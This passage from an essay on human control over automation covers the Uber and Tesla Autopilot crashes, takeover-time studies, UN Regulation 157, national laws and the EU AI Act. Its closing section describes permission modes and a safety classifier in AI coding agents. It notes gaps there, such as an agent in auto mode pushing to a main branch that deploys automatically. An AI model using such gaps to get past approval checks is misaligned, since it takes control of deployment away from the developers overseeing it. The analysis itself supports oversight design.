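Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, and she glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no such activity.

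The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from Herzberg. Investigators estimated that braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the car in time. The car needed only about 22 metres to stop, which at a steady speed would have given the operator longer, roughly 2.6 seconds. In either case, the operator would have had to be watching the road already.

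The investigators named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. They also criticised Arizona's supervision of testing and noted that Herzberg, who had methamphetamine in her blood, had crossed unsafely. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. The better such a system works, the more likely its operator is to stop checking it, which researchers call automation complacency. The investigators wrote that "humans are very poor at this task" of monitoring automation.

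Uber had removed some protections against this problem and never introduced others. It used to put two people in each car, but about five months before the crash it gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's. In less than a year, Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking its phone rules. It had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. After the crash, it put a second person back in the car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed cameras that warned operators when they looked away for several seconds.

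Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. In March 2019 the county attorney who had reviewed the case said there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The outcome partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez had more control than that phrase suggests, since she could have watched the road and knew it was her job. But people at Uber had decided to rely on a lone human monitor, remove the backup braking and leave the recordings unwatched. They too were in a position to understand what might happen, but the tracing condition doesn't prevent a prosecutor from charging only the driver.

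### A jury divides the blame

A civil jury can split fault between a driver and a company, as one did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

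The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts before trial. On that kind of road, Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee had overridden the limit by pressing the accelerator while the car continued to steer. About 66 seconds before the crash, a message on the display warned that the cruise control would not brake. The car later detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but gave no audible warning and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the collision, when the car had about 46 metres left to travel and McGee was reaching for the floor.

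The division of work was confusing, because McGee was controlling the speed, the car was steering, and neither was dealing with the obstacles ahead. Even the lawyers disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency braking. The accelerator's effect also depends on how far the driver presses it. McGee never pressed it more than 20 per cent of the way, which left Autopilot engaged, but in a fatal crash in Texas the driver pressed it fully and overrode the system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

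McGee accepted that he was responsible for driving safely, and admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet. At his speed, he would have covered that distance in about 11 seconds. But he testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warned about this combination of accepting responsibility and overestimating the machine.

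Tesla had evidence of how the driver used Autopilot. In three months of ownership, he had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again. On the final trip, he already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering function was for highways and limited-access roads, but let drivers turn it on elsewhere.

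Tesla's best argument was that people also drop phones in ordinary cars. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee might have crashed without Autopilot, and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. In August 2025 the jury nevertheless found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) gives the full compensation figures.

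| | Full award | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |

Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, although the jury had assigned it only a third of the fault. Without the punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, it would have owed less than $43 million.

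Tesla asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or change the judgment. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla then appealed to the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) supported reversal, as did business and insurance groups in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would be about $128 million if based on Tesla's share of the compensation. The appeal still appeared to be pending in early December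 2026.

### How long a takeover takes

Both cars handed over control far too late for a person to respond. To find out how much time people need, researchers usually put them in a driving simulator, let the car drive, and then ask them to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 such studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from about 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. People took over faster when the situation was urgent, they had practised in the same experiment, or the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower if they had been holding a device or looking away from the road.

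Many of those experiments involved staged emergencies. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, instead asked 26 people to take over on a simulated motorway when there was no hurry. The median takeover took about 4.6 seconds for people with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for people who had been reading. The slowest took 25.7 seconds.

A car at 100 km/h, almost exactly McGee's speed, covers 27.8 metres every second. Multiplying by the takeover time gives the distance it travels before the driver takes control:

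| Takeover | Time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average across the 129 studies | 2.7 s | 75 m |
| Median with no hurry, after reading | 6.1 s | 169 m |
| Slowest with no hurry | 25.7 s | 714 m |

The car travels more than 600 metres further during the slow takeover than during the average one, and the driver still has to brake or steer after that. The slowest person in the second experiment was under no pressure and might have been quicker in an emergency. But designers can't rely on urgency to speed up drivers who don't yet know the situation is urgent.

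A car's warning has to be long enough for slow drivers as well as typical ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car gives ten seconds' notice, drivers take five seconds on average to take over, and one takeover in 50 takes longer than ten. If all the cars of that model make 100,000 handovers a day, drivers will take over too late in 2,000 of them. Making the average driver a second faster would not reduce that number if the slow takeovers stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times vary more in conditions where the average is longer.

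Average takeover times can also hide how long drivers need to regain full control of the car, because the measurement usually ends when the driver first steers, brakes or switches the automation off. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds after a handover before their steering became stable, in which time a car at 100 km/h travels about a kilometre.

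Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched the system off, so by the usual measure she had regained control. Autopilot had also switched off before McGee hit the Tahoe. A log that recorded only who was in control at the moment of impact would show the human in both cases.

More recent research gives mixed support to the idea of helping people through a handover. Weaver and DeLucia (2022) combined 51 experiments in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*. People performed worse after doing other tasks, especially tasks that used the same senses or abilities as driving. The review found weak evidence that shorter warnings made performance worse. Giving drivers extra information during handovers made no detectable difference.

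### Keeping the driver's hands on the wheel

Another approach avoids a sudden handover by keeping the driver involved all the time. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of dividing the steering. They tested 24 people in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The participants were aged 23 to 36 and came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology.

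Under traded control, the driver took over by turning the wheel with a force above a small threshold, and the car began to take control back once the force had stayed below that threshold for a second. The shared control was haptic, meaning the driver could feel the car's steering as a force on the wheel.

Each participant drove eight times with automation, four times in each mode, overtaking slower traffic on a two-way road. The car kept a constant 50 km/h, and participants could steer but not brake. Once on every drive, the car failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist as though it had not detected him. The participant had to correct the steering to avoid a collision.

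The researchers had stated their main predictions in advance and tested them in what they call a confirmatory analysis. Four of their eight predictions about behaviour held. With shared control, participants:

- reacted faster to the failure;
- kept a larger safety margin, measured as the shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist;
- used less force at the peak of their steering;
- intervened more often.

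The modes did not differ detectably in how much the driver and car steered against each other, or in how smooth the drive was. Reaction times differed by 1.33 standard deviations, which is a large difference, but safety margins differed by only about a third of a standard deviation.

The reaction times are also not quite comparable. Under traded control, a reaction began when the driver took authority from the car. Under shared control, it began when the driver's force opposed the car's, so someone who was only holding the wheel steady might have counted as reacting as soon as the car began to turn. The researchers measured the safety margin the same way in both modes, so it is better evidence that shared control helped, though the effect was smaller.

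After each drive, participants rated their experience. The researchers had made 15 predictions linking these ratings to behaviour, and only one held: the more the driver and car steered against each other, the less participants felt that the car understood them. Slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of having enough control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. This is a problem for measuring control by asking drivers about it.

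The comparison of ratings between the two modes was exploratory, so it can suggest ideas for later studies but doesn't confirm them. Participants rated shared control higher for sufficient control, and the modes seemed to differ in how well people felt they were working with the car. In written comments, some people liked having constant access to the wheel. Others disliked forces that opposed what they wanted to do, and one felt less responsible when the car forced a manoeuvre.

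George and colleagues caution that their small and similar group of participants limits how far the findings apply. They present the results as preliminary evidence for their evaluation method, not as general facts about human and machine driving. They also left out features that a good version of either mode might have, such as warnings under traded control. Participants knew that the car might fail, and it failed on all eight automated drives within about a quarter of an hour. So the experiment can't show whether holding the wheel would keep someone alert on a route as familiar as Vasquez's, which she had completed 73 times.

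The drivers' feeling that the car understood them was also an illusion, because the car followed a recorded path and could not adapt to anyone. Drivers can therefore feel that a machine responds to their reasons, as the tracking condition requires, even when it does not.

### Feeling able to take over

Owners of real cars can have a similar feeling. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed interviews with 99 people who used a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which they still had to supervise. The researchers looked for passages about driving tasks, safety and trust, and judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted.

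People's sense of safety usually matched whether the car braked the way they wanted. In all 21 cases where people felt unsafe about braking, the car had failed to do what they wanted. But in seven of the 26 cases where they felt safe, the car had braked in a way they didn't want. Some of these drivers felt safe because they could step in. One kept a foot near the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly, and another pressed the brake whenever the car approached a stop sign too fast.

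Both drivers had a habit that made a quick takeover more likely, so their confidence may have been justified. But the researchers interviewed people about how safe they felt and did not time their reactions. They also recruited them through social media, and a keyword search could miss experiences described in other words. Drivers who often correct small mistakes learn that they can do so, but they may learn little about handling a rare failure that comes while they are looking at a phone.

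### Share the driving, remove the fallback driver, or improve the handover

Better handovers are most useful when the car can predict that the driver will need to take over. A car approaching the end of its mapped route can sound an alert early, check that the driver is watching, and slow down if she doesn't respond. Vasquez managed this kind of handover in three seconds. But the same car recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg, less than half the average takeover time in the simulator studies. A better alert would have given Vasquez enough time only if the software had also recognised the danger sooner.

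Shared control is better suited to silent failures, because a driver who is already steering may feel the car begin to turn the wrong way even without a warning. The Delft results are encouraging on that point. But shared control demands constant effort, which removes much of the reason for buying the automation, and a driver with a hand on the wheel may still not be watching the road. McGee's foot was on the accelerator throughout. Shared steering would also not have helped him unless he had known to brake, and the Delft participants had no brake to use.

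The third option is for the car to handle its own emergencies within set conditions and never depend on a person inside it. No driver, however slow to react, then has to take over in time. It also becomes harder for a manufacturer to rely on the driver as a backup in its design and then blame the driver in court. But this option works only if the automated system is good enough. If Uber had taken Vasquez out of the car, the software would still have driven into Herzberg. A company that removes the fallback driver needs software that recognises hazards, a way to stop the car safely, and a willingness to take responsibility for failures.

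For consumer cars that still need supervision, the strongest case is for combining the first two options and adding automatic braking that works whether the person or the car is driving. Planned handovers should give even slow drivers enough time to take over, and between handovers the car should keep checking that the driver is paying attention. It should stop offering automation to a driver who repeatedly ignores these checks, instead of letting him reset the system by shifting into park. Manufacturers should let drivers read or watch films only once the car no longer needs them to take over within seconds. Lawmakers have begun to set minimum times for such handovers, and they must also decide what the car has to do when nobody responds.

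## UN Regulation 157 and other laws on taking back control

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires a car with an automated lane keeping system to keep driving until somebody takes over, and to stop if nobody does. These systems steer and control the car's speed for long periods without input from the driver. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021, and later that year Germany's vehicle authority gave the first approval, to a Mercedes-Benz system. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation.

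These systems may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical separation between the two directions of traffic. The original text limited them to 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. They are level 3 on the SAE scale.

The driver and the system can change the level of autonomy in different ways. Only the driver can start the system, and she can override it. The system can signal that she must take over, but it has to keep driving until she does or until it has stopped the car, except after certain severe failures. The autopilots on Flight 447 and in McGee's Tesla were not required to do this, and both switched off when the crew or driver was unprepared to take over.

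### One handover, second by second

Both planned and unplanned events can trigger a transition demand. A planned event is known in advance, such as reaching the motorway exit on the driver's route. The system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. For these, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

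Suppose heavy rain starts while a car is travelling at 100 km/h and the driver is watching a film on its display. The rain is too much for the sensors, so the system issues a transition demand. The table shows what happens if she does nothing and the car holds its speed for the first ten seconds.

| Time since the demand | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Stops the film, shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, and sounds a tone or vibrates | 0 m |
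| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning more urgent and adds a vibration or jolt if it hasn't already | 111 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, with hazard lights on | 278 m |
| About 17 s | Comes to a standstill | 374 m |

A minimum risk manoeuvre (many authors write "minimal") is an automatic stop in the safest place the car can reach. The system should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 27.8 metres per second, the total distance is

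27.8 × 10 + 27.8² ÷ (2 × 4) = 278 + 96 = 374 m

Pulling over to the hard shoulder would take longer. The regulation requires any system that works above 60 km/h to be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre. A slower system may stop the car in its lane, where other traffic could hit it from behind.

Suppose the driver responds after six seconds, when the car has travelled 167 metres. She takes the wheel, and the system switches off once it has confirmed that she is attentive, for example from the direction of her gaze. It must not switch to ordinary cruise control or another function that keeps steering or controlling the speed, so she doesn't have to work out which parts of the driving are still automatic. Emergency braking, which was off in Uber's test car, has to stay on.

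Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in simulator studies, but the slowest driver in one study took 25.7 seconds. In this example, her car would have stopped almost nine seconds before she took over.

The ten seconds are the minimum time before the car begins to stop, not the minimum time before it reaches a hazard. A system that drives at up to 100 km/h needs sensors that reliably detect objects at least 90 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in 3.2 seconds at that speed. If a stationary lorry appears at that range, the system has to brake without waiting for the driver. The car needs about 77 metres to stop when braking at 5 metres per second squared. Regulation 157 requires the system to handle such emergencies, for which Uber had relied on its operator.

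The protection is weakest after a severe failure, such as a sudden loss of tyre pressure or a fault in the brakes. The system may then begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately, and it may no longer meet the regulation's other requirements. Such a failure also makes the car harder to drive by hand, so the driver could be in a similar position to the crew of Flight 447.

### Available is not the same as attentive

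The system monitors the driver throughout the trip. It must issue a transition demand if she leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt. It must also check that she is available, using at least two signs, such as blinking, open eyes or a deliberate movement of the head. Each sign counts for at most 30 seconds. If the system can't confirm two of them, it gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

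A driver who falls asleep could therefore count as available for 30 seconds, then sleep through 15 seconds of warning and ten seconds of the demand to take back control. The car would begin to stop after 55 seconds, when it had travelled about 1.5 kilometres. A system that detects closed eyes could react much sooner.

A driver who is reading can be available without being attentive. The regulation requires attention only at the moment of takeover, when the driver must be looking at the road or the mirrors, or have her head turned towards the driving task. The car must stop any film playing on its own display at that point, but it cannot stop one playing on her phone.

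### What counts as a deliberate override

Accidental inputs are a problem for any system that a person can override by touch. A driver might brush the wheel with her knee, or press the brake in surprise without being ready to steer. Regulation 157 therefore gives different inputs different effects:

- **Steering:** she overrides the system if she turns the wheel hard enough and for long enough. The threshold depends partly on whether she is attentive.
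- **Braking:** if she brakes harder than the system, her braking takes priority. The system switches off only if she is also holding the wheel. Otherwise it keeps steering and issues a transition demand.
- **Accelerating:** the system may let her accelerate, but still has to meet the regulation's safety requirements. This input also triggers a transition demand unless she is holding the wheel and takes over.
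- **The off switch:** she needs something like a double press, and the system must make sure that she is in control of the steering.

Under Regulation 157, when McGee pressed the accelerator, his Tesla would have had to signal him to take over, and to keep avoiding collisions until he did.

The regulation allows the system to weaken or ignore a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision, and to delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre. In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's story about John, the car also overrides its driver, disconnecting the wheel because he is about to drive away from a crash victim. The regulation allows the system to override the driver only to prevent a collision, not to enforce other duties.

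After a minimum risk manoeuvre, the driver can't use the system again until she restarts the engine. This rule would have made it a little harder for McGee to keep resetting the system, but a determined driver could still restart the car every time.

### Recording who was in control

Every car with such a system must carry a recorder for automated driving. It logs when the system switches on or off and which input switched it off. It also logs each transition demand and its cause, any driver input that the system suppressed, emergency and minimum risk manoeuvres, severe failures and collisions. Each entry includes the date, the time and the software version in use. Investigators must be able to read the data after a crash.

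These entries help with tracing because they show an investigator who was in control at the moment of impact, whether the system had issued a demand, why, and roughly how much time the driver had to respond. The investigator can also trace the software version to the manufacturer, which must tell the approval authority beforehand which situations will produce a demand.

The log still gives little detail about a handover. Its times need to be accurate only to within one second, so two entries logged two seconds apart could describe events separated by almost no time or by about four seconds. The recorder must, however, keep entries with the same time in order. Investigators may be able to get finer data from the separate event recorder that many cars carry.

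Other omissions matter more for responsibility. The required entries don't identify the driver or record what the sensors detected, where she was looking or whether she understood the warning. The listed reasons for switching off don't include the driver taking hold of the wheel while watching the road, although that is a valid response to a transition demand. Nobody can tell from a log whether the seller explained the system properly, which is part of what the tracing condition requires.

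### The duties of the person who takes over

Regulation 157 covers the approval of cars and leaves the driver's duties to national law. Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to set these duties, and Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. The two laws differ in the status they give the person in the driver's seat.

| | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Status while the system drives | Still legally the driver | "User-in-charge", immune from prosecution for how the car drives |
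| Before any demand | May look away but must remain perceptive enough to take over | Must remain fit to drive and able to take over |
| After a demand | Must take over without delay | Must take over before the transition period ends, when the immunity ends too |
| If the system should have issued a demand but didn't | Must take over if obvious circumstances show that the system is no longer suitable | Generally keeps the immunity |

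The last row makes the biggest difference to blame. Suppose a German driver is reading her email, as the law allows, when the car enters roadworks that its system cannot handle. The car gives no warning and hits a barrier. A prosecutor could argue that the roadworks were obvious. She could answer that they were obvious only to someone watching the road, which the law had not required her to do. The word "perceptive" doesn't settle how much she should have noticed. A British user-in-charge would have a much clearer defence, because the car was driving and had not asked her to take over.

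In German law, "without delay" means without *culpable* delay, so a court can allow for the time a reasonable person needs to look up and understand the situation. The British Act instead uses a defined transition period, which must be long enough for the user to prepare and take control, and the car must cope safely if she doesn't. This is easier to apply, but the cutoff is strict. A driver who has a stroke during the transition period loses her immunity when it ends, just as she would if she had ignored the alarm. A prosecutor would still have to prove an offence, but she has to rely on ordinary criminal law for protection.

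Both countries also try to compensate victims without waiting for a decision about blame. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable regardless of fault, while the driver is liable unless she can show she wasn't at fault. In Britain, a 2018 Act makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The 2024 Act also makes a company answerable to the regulator for how each authorised car drives. The government has aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet tested the immunity.

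Of the two, the British law does more to protect people from blame when they had no fair chance to act. That protection depends on the authorities correctly judging that the car can drive itself, and it doesn't cover drivers of the far more common cars that still need supervision.

Those cars come under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance, which leaves the driver responsible for control at all times. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, updated rules allow such a car to overtake on a motorway without the driver's confirmation and while her hands are off the wheel. Mütze (2024) pointed out in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* that she would remain responsible for a collision even though she had not made the manoeuvre. The car checks that she is looking ahead, but she may not know that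 it is about to change lanes. This arrangement is much more likely than Regulation 157 to produce a moral crumple zone.

### The UN's 2026 rules for automated driving

Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping on motorways. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two broader texts on automated driving systems. One is draft Regulation 185, for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other is a global technical regulation, which countries can adapt to their own legal systems.

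UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, but this was too early for Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) formally notified governments on 30 July, giving them six months to object. The regulation was therefore still a draft in early December 2026, and will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

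According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the new rules distinguish features that need a fallback user from features that don't. A fallback user is a person who must take over on request. The system must check that this person is ready before transferring control. If nobody is available or nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe, controlled state.

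Human help may also be useful in situations that aren't emergencies. Draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* suggests that a car could properly respond to instructions from a road-safety agent, such as a police officer directing traffic, by handing control to the fallback user. The same website's *ADS* (2026) summarises a proposed amendment to the global text that would require recordings to include images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. The images could fill one of the gaps in Regulation 157's recorder by showing what was in front of the car.

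The new drafts contain fewer fixed limits than Regulation 157, which specifies four seconds, ten seconds and 90 metres. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars on the road and its safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. This suits a rule that has to cover robotaxis and lorries as well as motorway cars, because no single number of seconds would be right for all of them. But the manufacturer then has to justify the time it gives a fallback user, and the authority has to be able to judge that justification.

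The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, welcomed the rules. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), it argued that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving, and that countries should define the fallback user's role in the same way. The German and British laws still define that role very differently.

### The United States: check the car after it is on the road

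The United States supported the global text, but it has no federal regulation on automated driving systems. American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet existing safety standards. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, explains that under the 1998 agreement behind the global text, a country that supports the text should begin its own process for adopting it or explain in writing why it can't. In March, the law firm Sidley wrote in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States "almost certainly will not" turn the text into American regulations. Sidley also mentions the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February to replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework.

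Oversight therefore comes mainly after deployment, through investigations and recalls. Consumer Reports (2026) asked NHTSA to require independent checks of safety cases. It also asked for crash reports to include whether the system had requested a takeover or tried to reach a safe state by itself. Without these facts, the agency can't tell whether the person in the car had a chance to prevent the crash.

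American policy has also treated human control of cars differently from human control of weapons. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compares a military directive that required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" with a 2018 transport policy that no longer assumed an automated vehicle needs human control, although some states required safety drivers. The paper distinguishes direct control, such as the power to override a machine, from indirect control, which comes from justified trust in the machine's performance. If the passenger never has to take over, indirect control may be enough. A level 3 car needs both, because the passenger has to trust it for an hour and then take over.

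### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies the idea of human intervention to a much wider range of machines. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, including many that assess creditworthiness, rank job applicants or decide which emergency patients go first. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

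- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is behaving abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

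None of this is enforceable yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU adopted it in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

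Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to cars. The Act leaves cars to the EU's rules on vehicle approval, which future legislation must bring into line with the Act's requirements.

### A button that works and a person who can use it

A provider could satisfy a narrow reading of Article 14 with a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and an override button. None of these shows that the overseer will catch a serious mistake. Participants in the firefighting experiment had such a button but rarely used it to correct the more autonomous robot.

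Some invented numbers show how large the gap could be. Suppose a bank's software wrongly refuses 20 loans a day, and a reviewer can reverse each refusal. She notices something odd in 60 per cent of the wrong refusals and makes the right decision in 80 per cent of those. She therefore corrects

20 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 9.6

or about ten a day. If the bank then doubles the number of files she has to check and she notices only 30 per cent of the mistakes, she corrects about five. Her authority, her training and the button are the same in both cases.

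Regulators can cite the word "effectively" in Article 14 to demand more. The EU's standards bodies are still writing the technical standards for high-risk systems, and Data Protection Report gives this as a reason for the delay. A provider that follows the finished standards will be presumed to comply with the Act, so it matters a lot whether those standards include tests of people as well as software. One possible test is to mix known errors with ordinary cases, give the overseers a realistic workload, and count how many errors they correct in time.

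Such tests have limits. People may be more alert when they expect errors, and a provider could choose errors that are easy to spot. The provider also doesn't control how many files a bank gives each reviewer, so the bank would have to repeat the test under its own conditions. For moral decisions, it may be impossible to count the errors, because reasonable people disagree about which decisions are wrong. The firefighting researchers had this problem when choosing a "correct" threshold.

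Regulation 157 avoids much of the problem because it does not depend on the driver taking over successfully. It requires the car to give the driver enough time to take over safely, and to deal with a driver who never responds. In Zilberstein's terms, this is close to a strong semi-autonomous system, which stays safe even if help comes late. The approach works when the machine has a reasonably safe default, such as stopping on the hard shoulder. It is harder to apply to hospital triage, where patients get worse if the software stops.

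Regulators could combine the two approaches. Where a machine can reach a safe state by itself, they should require it to do so and treat human intervention as extra protection. Where it can't, the provider and the organisation using it should have to show that trained people usually catch serious errors under a normal workload. If most people fail such a test, a court would have good reason to ask why the system was in use rather than blame one overseer for the same failure.

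## Permission settings in AI coding agents

Software developers who use AI coding agents get more chances to intervene than most people who work with automated systems. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands on the developer's computer. The developer may get dozens of approval requests a day, each a chance to stop a mistake. She can also choose a setting that produces few requests.

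### Choosing what to approve

Claude Code has six permission modes, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*:

- Manual: the agent asks before most edits, commands and uses of the network.
- Accept edits: it edits files in the project folder freely, but asks before most other commands.
- Plan: it explores the project and proposes a plan, and normally can't edit anything until the user approves it.
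- Auto: a second AI model, the classifier, checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond the user's request.
- Don't ask: apart from harmless steps such as reading files, the agent may do only what somebody has approved in advance.
- Bypass permissions: almost everything runs without a check. Anthropic recommends this only on isolated machines.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls in Codex. The sandbox, which the operating system enforces, limits the files and network connections that the agent can reach. The approval policy determines when the agent has to ask for approval. By default, Codex edits files and runs commands inside the project folder, and asks before it leaves the folder or uses the internet. OpenAI's *Permission modes* lists two alternatives. One keeps the same sandbox but sends approval requests to a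 reviewing agent instead of the user, and the other gives Codex full access to the computer.

In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both moved away from asking users about every change. Anthropic began making auto mode the default on 14 August. Six days later, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), OpenAI retired a policy under which Codex asked before running any command that could change something.

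Claude Code is mixed-initiative, but the software changes the level of autonomy on its own only to give the user more control. The user can switch modes at any time with a keyboard shortcut. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the agent goes back to asking for approval. Approving the next action resumes auto mode, so one click both permits a command and raises the level of autonomy. The keyboard shortcut also does different things in different situations, like a knob on the Airbus that crashed near Strasbourg. It normally changes the mode, but when a plan is waiting for approval, it approves the plan.

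Claude Code handles unanswered requests better than the first version of Friday, which acted by itself if its user hadn't answered within five minutes. If an agent in auto mode tries to delete the user's whole home folder, a user in a terminal has two minutes to answer the request for approval. If she doesn't, Claude Code refuses the command and the agent continues with other work.

### One bug fix under two settings

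Suppose an online shop applies a discount twice, and a developer asks Claude Code to fix the bug and deploy the fix. The agent must open a pull request, a proposal to change the project's main code. Another developer usually reviews the proposal. The table assumes each step takes a single command.

| Step | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code and find the bug | Runs without asking | Runs without asking |
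| Edit the file | Developer approves | Runs without asking |
| Run the tests | Developer approves | Classifier checks |
| Commit the change (save it in the project's history) | Developer approves | Classifier checks |
| Push it to the shared repository | Developer approves | Classifier checks and normally allows it |
| Open a pull request | Developer approves | Classifier checks and normally allows it |
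| Merge the pull request | Developer approves | Classifier blocks it unless a person has approved the pull request |
| Deploy to the live shop | Developer approves | Classifier blocks it unless the developer has clearly authorised it |

In manual mode, the developer makes seven decisions after her request, and more if the agent edits several files or reruns the tests. In auto mode, people make two decisions. Someone approves the pull request, and the developer authorises the deployment. Her original request may not count as authorisation, because an approval has to name the action and what specifically makes it dangerous.

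In its default setting, Codex would edit the file and run the tests without asking. It would ask before committing, because the sandbox protects the folder that holds the project's history, and again before pushing, which needs internet access.

The two human decisions in auto mode depend on how the shop releases its software. Many companies automatically deploy whatever reaches the main branch, the official copy of the code. Auto mode normally allows the agent to push to that branch, so at such a company the agent could release the fix to customers without running a deploy command. The developer can prevent this by adding a rule that makes the agent ask before every push, or the company can protect the branch so that nobody can push to it without a review.

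### A freeze that existed only in words

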